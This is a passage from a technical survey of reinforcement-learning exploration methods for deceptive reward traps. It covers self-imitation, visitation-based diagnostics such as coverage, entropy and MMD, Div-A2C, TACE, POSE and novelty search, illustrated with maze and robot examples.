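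Randomness is a second limit. DTSIL can handle a slightly different starting position or an action that sometimes repeats, because the agent needs to follow the route only approximately. When the starting position varies a lot, it has to choose a demonstration that began somewhere similar. Guo and colleagues used this version to find a distant target in a simulated building and to put a cereal box into the right bin with a robot arm. The arm earned 0.5 points for picking up the box and lost 0.5 for dropping it in the wrong place. PPO with a count bonus never had an episode with a positive total, while DTSIL learned to lift the box, then carry it over the bins, and finally place it correctly.

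When the layout changes, an old route may lead into a wall. For 12 mazes that appeared in random order, Guo and colleagues replaced the trajectory-following policy with two policies, one to choose places to go and one to get there. During training, these worked better than PPO with a bonus, but they succeeded in only some of six new test mazes.

### Self-imitation since 2025

Recent methods mostly still repeat good episodes but change how they select them or how strongly they copy them. They are better at preventing forgetting than at finding rewards the agent has never seen.

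*Match or Replay* (Chaudhary, Behera and Mondal, 2026) replays entire successful trajectories to PPO as if the current policy had just produced them. In a set of 3D arenas, PPO alone reached the goal a few times and then lost the ability, while PPO with replay kept it. Each arena had only one source of reward, so copying the best trajectories couldn't lead the agent to a lesser one. Across the paper's robot and maze tasks, imitating 10% to 30% of the time worked best, and imitating more often usually did worse.

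They also combined replay with the RND bonus on three Atari games. Compared with RND alone, the score rose from 3,906 to 4,363 on Gravitar and from 3,282 to 3,589 on Solaris, but fell from 1,859 to 1,813 on Venture. These results are weak evidence that the combination helps, because the differences are small and the RND-only scores come from Burda and colleagues' original runs.

Yamani, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition as Reinforcement*, go further by having the agent physically repeat its best episodes. After each record-setting episode, the agent performs the same actions again for a fixed number of episodes, from slightly different starting positions, and learns from the results. This sped up learning on most of eight simulated robot tasks. In a deceptive maze, though, the first record would probably come from reaching an apple, so the agent would spend its next episodes around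 the apple too. Replaying fixed actions failed in Guo and colleagues' maze when the starting position varied.

*Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* (Jia and Chen, 2026) judges past episodes by how quickly they succeeded, because an agent can earn a high return by collecting small intermediate rewards without finishing the task efficiently. The method, TSIL, keeps the five fastest successful trajectories for each starting configuration and copies the faster ones more strongly. If the fastest known success took 40 seconds, a trajectory of that length gets a weight of 2, and one that took 80 seconds gets 1.5. On 30 robot and grid-world tasks, TSIL had a higher overall success rate than ordinary SIL with the same amount of replay.

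In the Apple-Gold maze, this rule would ignore the apples if the designer defined success as reaching the gold. But that definition gives the algorithm information that the reward alone doesn't. TSIL also has no successes to copy until the agent first reaches the gold. Early in training it copies high-return trajectories instead, which in this maze would be routes to the apples.

### Predicting when copying helps

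*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026) introduces OPR, a method that copies how often each action occurs in the agent's ten best stored episodes instead of copying the trajectories themselves. It adds a reward bonus for actions that are more common in those episodes than in the agent's current behaviour. On 49 Atari games, PPO with this bonus reached a median of 148.4% of the human score after 10 million steps. SIL did clearly worse with the same base algorithm and amount of experience.

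They also propose a test of whether such copying will help:

$$\Phi = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a P_{\text{good}}(a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\Big],$$

where $P_{\text{good}}(a)$ is the share of action $a$ in the best episodes and $A^\pi$ is the advantage under the current policy. If $\Phi$ is positive, a small step towards the best episodes should raise the expected return, and if it is negative, the step should lower it. The sign was right on all seven games where the bonus had a meaningful effect, after they excluded James Bond.

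At the fork in the first maze, however, following this test would keep the agent in the trap. The apple turn has an advantage of 0.45 and the treasure turn −0.45, so $\Phi$ is 0.45 if the ten best episodes all went to the apple and −0.45 if they all reached the treasure. The test therefore predicts that copying the apple episodes will help and that copying the treasure episodes will hurt. Both predictions are correct for the next small update, because the agent still gets lost in the treasure passage 99 times out of 100. But an agent that followed them would reject the episodes it needs to copy to learn the way to the treasure. Pham and colleagues tested a version that turns the bonus on and off using a similar running estimate. It raised the median score on ten Atari games by 17.4 percentage points over plain PPO, averaged across seeds, which shows that the short-term prediction is useful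 on ordinary tasks.

Copying too early can also trap language models that learn to use tools. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) found that ordinary self-imitation made a model overfit to its few early successes, after which its entropy collapsed and it stopped exploring. Without a separate reward for using tools, the model also stopped writing code, because its first programs produced errors, and went back to reasoning in text. The team's method, SPEAR, gradually reduces a reward for tool use while increasing the weight of self-imitation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised the success rate from 72.8% to 88.9% on a set of simulated household tasks and from 56.8% to 77.5% on a simulated shopping site.

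## Where six agents go in one maze: visitation counts as a diagnosis

It's hard to tell from an average score how an agent failed. Suppose an apple is worth 2 points, a treasure is worth 10, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either one. An agent that averages 2 points may be taking the apple every time, or it may be reaching the treasure in one episode out of five and finding nothing in the other four. The apple has trapped the first agent, while the second has escaped and needs more training to reach the treasure reliably. A map of where each agent spends its time makes the difference easy to see.

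In *Learning Diverse Policies with Soft Self-Generated Guidance*, Wang and colleagues drew such maps for six agents in a large grid maze with these rewards. Each agent starts in the bottom left corner, observes its coordinates and moves one square north, south, east or west. The apple is in the upper left room and the treasure is in the top middle room. Div-A2C is A2C with an extra term that pushes the policy away from its recent versions. POSE, the paper's proposed method, trains a team of agents that stay near their own best routes and away from one another.

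| Agent | Where it spends its time | Reaches the treasure? |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Around the apple | No |
| A2C | Around the apple | No |
| PPO with SIL | Around the apple | No |
| Div-A2C | Also in areas away from the apple | No |
| PPO with a count bonus | Across much of the maze, including areas with no reward | Yes, but unreliably |
| POSE | Across a wide area, with little time in irrelevant parts | Yes |

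The learning curves, averaged over eight runs, match the maps. They also show that the apple was the only reward Div-A2C collected, despite its wandering.

PPO and PPO with SIL have similar maps for different reasons. Both follow a gradient that favours the apple, but PPO with SIL also copies earlier apple episodes. The maps alone don't show which agent had a memory.

PPO with a count bonus didn't necessarily waste its time in the empty areas that Wang and colleagues call meaningless. They knew where the treasure was, but an agent that doesn't know has to search some empty rooms. The fault is to keep searching them after finding the treasure, and a map shows this only if it covers the later part of training separately.

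### Coverage and entropy

Two numbers commonly summarise a map. Coverage is the share of accessible states that the agent has visited at least once. Visitation entropy measures how evenly it spreads its time. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) uses both to compare how widely people explore when they demonstrate a task, with the formulas

$$C = \frac{N_{\text{visited}}}{N_{\text{total}}}, \qquad H = -\sum_s p(s)\log p(s),$$

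where $p(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$. This is the same entropy formula as in A2C's bonus, but here it applies to places instead of actions.

In a corridor of 11 squares, the apple is on square 1, the start is on square 2 and the treasure is on square 11. Agent A takes the apple in 45 episodes and walks to the treasure in one other episode. Agent B never reaches either reward and spends its time on squares 2 to 6. Each agent has 100 recorded positions.

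| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Squares 3–6 | Squares 7–11 | Coverage | Entropy | Entropy ÷ log 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 45 | 46 | 1 each | 1 each | 100% | 1.13 | 0.47 |
| Agent B | 0 | 20 | 20 each | 0 each | 45% | 1.61 | 0.67 |

For agent A, the two busy squares contribute 0.36 each to the entropy, and the nine others contribute 0.41 in total. The last column shows the entropy divided by its highest possible value, so that mazes of different sizes can be compared. *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare* (2026) reports its results in this form.

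Agent A ranks higher on coverage, and agent B ranks higher on entropy. To see that A has reached the treasure and B hasn't, we have to look at the count for square 11.

Coverage and entropy also give different results in real experiments. In the grid worlds of *SUN* (2026), every exploration method tested reached perfect coverage, but the entropies differed substantially because some methods kept returning to a few regions. The paper's maps use a logarithmic colour scale, which is useful for deceptive tasks. On a linear scale, a treasure square with one visit looks the same as a square with none when the apple's square has 10,000.

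A third measure gives most of its weight to neglected places. *Behavioral Exploration* (2025) describes a standard version,

$$\text{cov} = \Big(\sum_s \frac{1}{N(s)+\lambda}\Big)^{-1},$$

where $N(s)$ is the visitation count and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With $\lambda = 1$, agent A scores 0.22 and agent B 0.16, because B's six unvisited squares dominate its sum.

High values of these measures are desirable only while the agent is searching. In an open 50-by-50 grid, the shortest route between opposite corners passes through 99 squares, so an agent that has learned to walk straight to a treasure in the far corner covers about 4% of the grid. An agent that always walks to an apple ten moves away covers about 0.4%. Both agents have settled into a habit, and we can tell which habit is better only by comparing the rewards they reach. *Behavioral Exploration* adds that covering all of a very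 large space may be impossible or extremely wasteful, and instead measures coverage over the behaviours found in demonstrations.

### Success rate beside return

Success rate, the share of episodes that end at the best goal, resolves the ambiguity in the average score. If an agent in the apple-and-treasure maze has an average undiscounted return $R$ and a success rate $q$, the share of its episodes that end at the apple is

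$$\frac{R - 10q}{2}.$$

The remaining episodes end without a reward. When $R = 2$, every episode ends at the apple if $q = 0$, and none does if $q = 0.2$. This check needs no map and works in any task with two known rewards, but it requires knowing what the best goal is, which is often in doubt outside a test maze.

### A distance between routes

The remaining measure compares two sets of visits. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses a similarity function $k$, called a kernel, that is 1 for identical positions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Let $S_1$ be the average similarity between two randomly chosen positions on the first route, $S_2$ the same average for the second route, and $S_{12}$ the average similarity between a position on one route and a position on the other. Then

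$$\text{MMD}^2 = S_1 + S_2 - 2S_{12}.$$

The first two terms measure how tightly each route clusters, and the last measures how close the routes are to each other. The kernel is usually Gaussian, $k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2h^2}$ for positions $x$ and $y$, where $h$ sets how near two positions must be to count as close. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (2019) notes that with this kernel, MMD is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same.

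Suppose $h$ is 5 squares and two agents each stand still for a whole episode. Their squared MMD is 0.04 if they are 1 square apart, 0.79 at 5 squares, 1.73 at 10, and 2.00 at both 20 and 100. MMD can therefore show that an agent has left an old route, but not how much further it has gone since.

Two other properties of MMD matter when an algorithm tries to increase it. MMD ignores order, so a route and its reverse have a distance of zero if the kernel compares only positions. It also favours staying in one place over exploring. An agent that spreads its time evenly along a remote corridor of 40 squares has a clustering term of about 0.28, while one that stands still equally far away has a term of 1 and so gets the larger distance.

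### Which kind of "stuck"?

A trapped agent may be at a true local optimum, face a gradient too small to follow, have never found the larger reward, or have found it and forgotten it. The measures distinguish some of these cases.

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the treasure over time | Whether the agent ever found it, and whether it stopped returning | Why it stopped |
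| Coverage | How much of the maze the agent has ever reached | Whether it learned anything there |
| Visitation entropy | Whether the agent concentrates on a few places | Whether those places are the right ones |
| Return with success rate | How often it ends at the apple, the treasure or neither | Whether it found the treasure earlier |
| MMD from past routes | Whether its behaviour has changed | Whether the change is an improvement |

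Visitation counts can't distinguish a true local optimum from a tiny gradient, because the agent's visits pile up at the apple in both cases. A researcher has to intervene to tell them apart. In a small problem, slightly changing the policy and measuring the exact return would reveal any uphill direction. In a larger one, much longer training might reveal it. Starting some episodes next to the treasure instead tests whether the agent could learn the rest of the task if it got there.

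### Four rooms: travelling widely without scoring

Wide coverage doesn't guarantee a high return, even without small rewards to distract the agent. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mahankali, Hong and colleagues, 2024) tested four agents on a 50 by 50 grid divided into four rooms with one-square openings between them. Each agent always starts in the top right corner.

Their method, RLE, draws a random vector $z$ for each attempt and adds the reward $\phi(s)\cdot z$ for each state $s$, where $\phi$ is a neural network that turns the state into a list of numbers. One draw may give the highest rewards in the bottom left room and the next in the top left. The policy receives $z$ as an input, so it can learn to seek the states that the current $z$ rewards. The other agents were plain PPO, PPO with the RND bonus, and NoisyNet, which adds learned random noise to the network's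 weights.

PPO, RND, NoisyNet and RLE first trained for 2.5 million steps with no task reward. PPO's visits centred on the starting room. The other three regularly reached other rooms, and RLE's visits spread across all four rooms.

They then put a reward of 1 in the bottom left corner and trained each agent five times. RLE and NoisyNet averaged 0.6, which would fit three successful runs out of five. RND and PPO averaged 0, even though RND had looked much more like RLE than like PPO on the maps made without a reward. The rewarded corner is one of 2,500 squares, so an agent can visit every room and still miss it, or pass through it too rarely to learn the way back.

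The ranking also depends on the environment. RLE beat RND on most Atari games but did poorly on Montezuma's Revenge, where RND's bonus is most useful. The four-room grid has only one reward, so this test measures success with sparse rewards, not escape from a trap.

*CIG* (2026) makes the same point with numbers from grid tasks with doors and objects. Its agent gets a bonus for observations that reduce the uncertainty in its model of the environment. The comparison includes E3B and APT, whose bonus directly rewards spreading out evenly. CIG's agent had lower visitation entropy than both on every task, but the most successes in five of six settings. When the researchers added a noisy-TV distraction to one maze, APT still had the highest entropy, about 2.75, but almost no successes, because its extra coverage was of distracting states. APT did well in the same kind of maze without the distraction,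 since that task requires visiting many scattered objects.

Covering the maze evenly is a more reasonable goal when there is no reward yet. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Kulkarni (2026) calculates policies that spread their long-run visits as evenly as possible, to collect data before a task exists. In a maze of 2,500 squares, an ideal explorer of this kind would spend 0.04% of its time at the treasure. That is enough to discover it, but someone still has to train a policy to go there.

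### When places are hard to count

The mazes above are easy to map because each square is a state. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) notes that counting visits directly is impractical in continuous spaces.

Dividing the space into cells makes counting possible again, but the result depends on the size of the cells. Suppose a robot walks 8 metres in a straight line across a hall of 10 by 10 metres. It has covered about 8% of the hall if the cells are 1 metre wide, but only 0.8% if they are 10 centimetres wide. Adding other variables multiplies the number of cells. Six joint angles, each divided into ten ranges, have a million combinations. Researchers therefore usually map only the robot's position, so the map doesn't show whether the robot is walking or lying on its back. In Montezuma's Revenge, a map of positions wouldn't show whether the agent is carrying a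 key.

With images, the problem is usually the opposite, because nearly every frame is new. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore counts unique observations and grid positions separately, and reports both alongside return and the policy's randomness. If an agent's observation coverage rises while its position coverage stays flat, it may be collecting new images of the same place. The paper divides observation coverage by the highest value any of its methods reached, so a score of 1 means the best coverage in the group, not complete coverage.

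Grouping states by their consequences can also go wrong when rewards are rare. One approach treats states as equivalent if they give the same immediate reward and lead to similar next states. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependency-Aware Trajectory-Level Behavioural Metric for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that uninformative rewards can make the learned descriptions collapse, so that different states look alike. They compare whole trajectories instead, giving more weight to pivotal states. In a deceptive maze, this could help separate two routes that look the same step by step but end at different rewards, though they tested the method on randomly generated environments in general.

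### Div-A2C: moving away from recent policies

Some algorithms use a measure of difference during training, to push the agent out of the trap. Hong, Shann and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add one to the ordinary training loss $L$:

$$L_D = L - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[\alpha\, D(\pi, \pi')\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi'$ is a recent one, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities and $\alpha$ is a weight. Training minimises the loss, so a positive $\alpha$ rewards the agent for acting differently from $\pi'$. After an update, $\alpha$ grows by 1% if the average divergence is at or below a threshold and shrinks by 1% otherwise.

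Hong and colleagues tested Div-DQN, a version of DQN, on grids where reaching the far corner earns a reward of 1. The deceptive version also has rewards of 0.001 scattered over the middle of the map, and its episodes end as soon as the agent collects any reward. The table shows average rewards over the last ten episodes.

| Agent | Deceptive, 50×50 | 100×100 | 200×200 | Sparse, 50×50 | 100×100 | 200×200 |
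|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Noisy DQN | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| Div-DQN | 0.202 | 0.604 | 0.208 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The DeceptiCoins experiments lacked this comparison because no one tested a version without the nearer coins. Here, the tiny rewards alone reduced Div-DQN's success rate from 100% to between 20% and 60%. On the smallest grid, they reduced DQN's success rate from about 30% to at most 1%. Div-DQN did better on the middle-sized grid than on the smallest one, which suggests that chance strongly affected the exact figures.

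Div-A2C compares the agent's current behaviour with only its five most recent policies, whereas the DQN version uses a large stored sample of past behaviour. After a few updates, the comparison no longer includes an older policy, so the agent can return to that policy's behaviour.

Div-A2C also adjusts $\alpha$ for each past policy according to its score, which can weaken the push away from a deceptive reward. Suppose one of the last five policies collects the apple every time and the worst of them collects nothing. In the "reactive" version, the apple policy gets a weight of 0, so the agent isn't pushed away from it. In the "proactive" version, it gets a weight of −1, which pulls the agent towards the apple. Hong and colleagues introduced this adjustment to make training stable, and it makes sense when the best recent policy is a good one.

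Differences between actions are also a poor guide to differences between destinations. Suppose two policies differ only at one fork, where the first turns left 90% of the time and the second 10%. The divergence at the fork is 1.76, but if the agent passes it once in a 40-step episode, the average is only 0.04. Suppose another two policies cross an open room whose walls lead both to the same corner. One moves north 60% of the time and east 40%, and the other does the reverse. Their average divergence is 0.08. The second pair therefore scores as more different, although only the first pair ends up in different places.

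### TACE: a penalty for repeating old mistakes

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive trajectory-constrained exploration strategy for deep reinforcement learning*, measure the difference between routes instead. Their method, TACE, starts with a few stored trajectories that lead to the smaller reward, taken from an earlier training run or from human players. The new agent maximises its return on condition that its own trajectories keep at least a distance $\delta$ from the stored ones, measured by squared MMD between positions. In practice, the agent trains on

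$$r + \sigma\,\min\{D_{\text{MMD}} - \delta,\ 0\},$$

where $r$ is the reward from the environment, $D_{\text{MMD}}$ is the distance from the nearest stored trajectory and $\sigma$ is a weight. The second term is a penalty inside the forbidden zone and zero outside it.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.5$, for example, an agent that repeats a stored route exactly loses 0.25 points per step. Over a ten-step walk to a goal worth 1 point, it loses 2.5 points, so the small goal is no longer attractive. TACE also raises $\sigma$ sharply when the agent enters the forbidden zone and lets it decay when the agent stays outside.

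Wang and colleagues tested this with PPO in two grid mazes. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. A goal worth 1 point is close by on the right, and a goal worth 6 points is in the top right corner. The episode ends when the agent reaches either goal, or after 160 steps in the smaller maze and 220 in the larger. DIPG is an earlier method that adds an MMD term with a fixed weight, and RIDE is an exploration bonus.

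| Method | 50×50: average reward | Success rate | 70×70: average reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.36 | 27% | 2.64 | 34% |
| Noisy A2C | 3.08 | 42% | 3.00 | 40% |
| Div-A2C | 4.18 | 64% | 3.00 | 40% |
| DIPG | 3.08 | 42% | 1.61 | 20% |
| NovelD | 4.50 | 75% | 2.25 | 38% |
| RIDE | 6.00 | 100% | 5.22 | 87% |
| TACE without adaptive $\sigma$ | 3.92 | 58% | 3.18 | 36% |
| TACE | 6.00 | 100% | 6.00 | 100% |

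We can work out how the agents failed from their average reward and success rate. The share of episodes that end at the small goal is the average reward minus six times the success rate. For PPO in the smaller maze, this is 0.74, which accounts for all its failures. It is zero for NovelD, and for RIDE in the larger maze. In these cases the agents avoided the trap, and their failed episodes ran out of time with no reward. They needed a more efficient search or more training, while PPO needed something to draw it away from the small goal.

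In the larger maze, DIPG's distance from the stored routes grew about as large as TACE's, but DIPG had the lowest success rate of all the agents, below plain PPO. About 41% of its episodes ended at the small goal, and 39% reached neither goal. An agent that avoids the stored routes still has many other places to search, and an undirected random walk of 160 steps typically ends only about 13 squares from its start. An agent that just leaves the forbidden zone therefore still has a sparse-reward problem to solve. TACE tries to address this by widening the zone gradually.

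The table's average of 3.18 points and 36% success rate for TACE without adaptive $\sigma$ can't both be right. An agent with that success rate can average at most 2.80 points, even if all its other episodes end at the small goal. In the smaller maze, where the figures are consistent, adaptive $\sigma$ raised the success rate from 58% to 100%.

TACE also has information the other agents lack, because someone has identified the stored routes as worth avoiding. If a task has several small goals, the agent may need a separate training run to learn a route to each of them before it finds the best one.

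### POSE: staying near good routes, as a team

POSE uses the same distance mainly in the opposite direction. It keeps each agent close to its own best past trajectories and relies on a team to cover different areas. Each round has four steps:

1. Every agent in the team plays several episodes in its own copy of the maze.
2. Each agent updates a small memory of good trajectories that end in the same region. A new one replaces the worst if it has a higher return, takes fewer steps or ends closer to the goal. Trajectories that earned nothing can also stay in the memory.
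3. Each agent updates its policy to increase its return, with a penalty for any new trajectory whose squared MMD from the nearest stored one exceeds a limit $\delta$.
4. All the policies then change slightly to increase the average MMD between each agent and its nearest teammate.

The penalty in step 3 compares positions rather than actions. SIL would train the agent to repeat each stored move, whereas POSE accepts any moves that keep it in roughly the same area. Wang and colleagues call this soft guidance and expect it to allow shortcuts and small extensions of the route.

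Step 4 should get the team past the apple. If one agent settles there, a teammate that follows it gets a low diversity score, so the update pushes the teammate elsewhere. The teammate can then keep unrewarded routes through other rooms in its memory and extend them a little at a time, much as DTSIL does.

A team's diversity can also overstate its usefulness. The CoverShare paper on orchards gives every policy in a team the same score, based on the entropy of their combined visits, and notes that this score can't identify which policy contributed the new coverage. POSE's measure compares each agent with its nearest teammate, so it can detect two agents doing the same thing but not an agent that keeps its distance by staying in an empty room.

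### Swimmers and ants

Both methods have also been tested on simulated robots, which have to learn how to move as well as where to go. In POSE's swimmer maze, a snake-like robot earns 200 points at a goal on the left and 500 at a goal on the right. In its ant maze, a four-legged robot finds a small reward at the lower goal and a larger one at the upper goal. Wang and colleagues ran each method five times.

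PPO and PPO with SIL often settled on the smaller rewards. SAC rarely reached the larger one, although it occasionally did in the swimmer maze. POSE's success rate rose to almost 100% within 200 rounds of training. All the methods did better with the swimmer than with the ant, which has more joints to control and can fall over.

DPPO, a version of PPO that collects experience with many parallel workers, also learned to reach the larger reward, but more slowly and less reliably. This suggests part of POSE's advantage comes from the amount of experience. A team of agents collects several batches per round while a single agent collects one, so comparing them by round favours POSE unless the single agents get larger batches.

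The swimmer mazes used to test TACE show that an agent that avoids one trap can get caught in another. In these tests, a higher-level policy chose among six movement skills that the robot had learned beforehand. One maze had goals worth 60 and 50 points. The earlier method on which TACE built went to the 50-point goal. A version with DIPG's distance term often reached the 60-point goal, and TACE reached it more often. A second maze had one more trap, with goals worth 90, 60 and 30 points. There the earlier method went to the 30-point goal, the DIPG version went to the 60-point goal, and only TACE reached the 90-point goal.

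In another test, a robot arm earned 10 points for putting its fingertip into a box and 60 for reaching a target elsewhere. TACE and RIDE both learned to reach the target, while PPO never did. RIDE uses an exploration bonus and doesn't store past mistakes to avoid, so a bonus is sometimes enough to escape the trap.

### How far to trust these results

The success rates rest on few runs. In the smaller TACE maze, three successes in eleven runs, with the other eight ending at the small goal, would give exactly PPO's 27% and 2.36 points, and seven in eleven would likewise give Div-A2C's 64% and 4.18. Eleven runs are enough to distinguish TACE's 100% from PPO's 27%, but not Div-A2C's 64% from PPO's. The shaded bands on the learning curves for the larger maze make the differences look clearer than they are, because they show only 0.35 standard errors either side of the average. A conventional 95%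 interval would be more than five times as wide.

The same group proposed POSE and TACE, designed the mazes and ran the competing methods. For POSE, they tuned each competitor's settings, which is better than using defaults, but a maze that suits one's own method can affect the results more than any setting. The POSE experiments also test only the complete method, so they don't show how much the guidance, the diversity term and having a team each contribute.

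All the grid agents observe their exact coordinates, and the MMD terms use the same coordinates, so the distance is meaningful and easy to compute. With camera images, the designers would first need a description in which nearby places look similar, and mistakes in it would distort both the guidance and the penalty. POSE may also get an advantage from its memory. If the memory ranks unrewarded trajectories by how close they end to the goal, it contains information about the treasure's location that the reward doesn't give.

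POSE also assumes that trajectories with higher returns lie within some bounded distance of the stored ones. With a Gaussian kernel, squared MMD can never exceed 2, so every trajectory meets this condition, and the guidance helps only if better routes lie much closer than that. This is plausible in another of the paper's mazes, where the agent earns increasing rewards for picking up a key, opening a door and reaching the treasure behind it, because a route that ends at the key is the first part of the best route. It is much less plausible when the apple and the treasure are in different rooms, and an agent that has stored only apple routes has to rely on its teammates.

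Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Trajectory-Oriented Policy Optimization with Sparse Rewards*, rely on the same idea but supply the routes as imperfect demonstrations, which the agent has to stay close to. Their maze has a key, a door and a treasure, and only the treasure gives a reward. Their agent found the treasure more successfully than SIL given the same demonstrations, while plain PPO often learned only to fetch the key.

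TACE assumes the opposite, that better routes lie far from the stored ones. This fits a maze where the small goal is a dead end. But if the stored routes lead to a key the agent needs, the penalty drives the agent away from it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that TACE may miss the value of routes that lead part of the way to the best goal. An agent in a new maze can't distinguish these two kinds of small reward.

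## Robots behind a wall: searching for new behaviour instead of reward

In most of the mazes so far, the trap was a separate, smaller prize. A robot can also get trapped when there is only one goal and it receives a reward at every step. Suppose a robot starts with a goal 10 metres straight ahead, and at each step it loses one point for every metre between it and the goal. A wall stands 4 metres in front of the starting point and extends 5 metres to either side. The robot moves 1 metre per step, and an episode lasts 50 steps.

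| What the robot does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Walks to the wall and stops | −306 |
| Walks to the wall, moves 3 metres sideways and stops | −338 |
| Walks round the end of the wall to the goal | −80 |

A robot that has learned to stop at the wall scores lower if it moves a little to either side, because this takes it further from the goal. A reward like this one, given at every step, is called dense. Like the household robot's reward based on distance to the coffee machine, it is deceptive only if going round the wall scores highest. In an episode of only 10 steps, stopping at the wall would score −66 and setting off round it −73, so the reward itself would favour the wrong behaviour.

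### From deceptive bits to a deceptive maze

Deception was already a topic in evolutionary computation, which improves a population of candidate solutions through random variation and selection. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) trace the idea to Goldberg's 1987 definition, which called a problem deceptive if short, high-scoring pieces of a solution didn't combine into the best whole.

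For example, suppose a string of three bits scores 8 if it contains no 1s, 6 if it contains one, 0 if it contains two and 10 if it contains three. Strings that begin with 0 average 5 points and strings that begin with 1 average 4, and the same is true of the other two positions. Strings that begin with 00 average 7, against 5 for 11. An algorithm that combines the pieces with the highest averages therefore arrives at 000 and misses 111.

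Researchers disagreed about how much deception mattered. Whitley concluded in 1991 that only problems with some deception are challenging, while others thought the idea was overemphasised. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the objective in a reasonable time. This looser definition would include problems whose reward is merely sparse, but their own test has a dead end like the one at the wall.

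In this test, a simulated robot has to reach a goal in a maze within a time limit. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four show roughly where the goal is. A neural network turns these readings into movements. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. In the harder of two mazes, some dead ends come close to the goal, and the search has to produce robots that finish much further away before it produces one that succeeds.

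Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of choosing which networks reproduce. The first favours robots that finish close to the goal, the second favours robots that finish somewhere new, and the third chooses at random. They ran each method 40 times per maze.

| Selection | Medium maze solved | Average robots tested | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
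| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Novelty search did better than both, so its success can't be explained by random wandering alone. The test is still in use. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) compares novelty search with newer methods on deceptive mazes, over ten runs each.

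### Measuring novelty

Novelty search needs a behaviour description, a short list of numbers that summarises what a policy did in an episode. In the maze, this is the robot's final position. A per-state exploration bonus pays an agent for each unfamiliar state it enters, whereas novelty search gives the whole policy one score. A generation goes like this:

1. Each robot runs for one episode, and the algorithm records its behaviour description $x$.
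2. The algorithm finds the $k$ most similar descriptions, $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$, in the current population and in an archive of past behaviours. The novelty score is the average distance to them:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

3. If the score exceeds a threshold, the description enters the archive.
4. The robots with the highest scores become the parents of the next generation.

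The algorithm checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to decide when to stop.

Suppose $k = 3$ and many robots have already finished in a dead end. If another robot stops there, at distances of 1, 1 and 2 units from its three nearest neighbours, its novelty is about 1.3. The first robot to finish in an unexplored side passage, at distances of 20, 21 and 22 units, has a novelty of 21, even if the passage is further from the goal. As more robots finish in the passage, novelty there falls, and the search starts to favour robots that finish elsewhere. The archive stores old behaviours, so robots that return to them earn little novelty.

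### A humanoid in a U-shaped trap

Lehman and Stanley's networks were tiny by later standards. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied novelty search to a humanoid robot whose network had about 167,000 parameters. They built on evolution strategies (ES), a method that changes a policy's parameters at random instead of working out which individual actions to encourage. In each generation, it makes $n$ copies of the policy, adds random noise $\sigma\epsilon_i$ to the parameters of copy $i$, runs every copy for a full episode and gives each a score $s_i$. It then updates the original:

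$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The parameters therefore move towards the changes that scored well. For the humanoid, $n$ was 10,000. The four versions differ mainly in the score:

- **ES** uses the total reward.
- **NS-ES** uses novelty and ignores the reward.
- **NSR-ES** uses the average of the two, after converting each to a ranking so that their scales match.
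- **NSRA-ES** uses $w$ times the reward plus $1-w$ times the novelty. The weight $w$ starts at 1, falls by 0.05 after 50 generations without a new best score, and rises by 0.05 whenever there is one.

The three novelty versions also train five policies that share an archive, and they update the more novel policies more often.

Conti and colleagues placed a three-sided enclosure a short distance in front of the humanoid, with the open side facing it, and rewarded the distance it travelled forwards. They described its behaviour by its final position. The table gives the median, over ten runs, of the best policy's score. The task without a trap had a different reward function, with points for staying upright and penalties for wasted energy, so scores are comparable only within a row.

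| Task | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trap | 5.3 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| Without the trap | 8,098.5 | 6,010.5 | 6,756.9 | 7,923.1 |

Plain ES got stuck in the enclosure in every run. NS-ES got past it but then progressed slowly, because its objective did not favour moving forwards over any other direction. NSRA-ES first got stuck like ES. When its score stopped improving, the reward's weight $w$ fell until the search for novelty got it out, and $w$ rose again with each new best score.

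Without the trap, NS-ES scored about a quarter less than ES because it ignored the reward. It still learned to walk, and the behaviour description helped, because a humanoid has to walk to reach new places.

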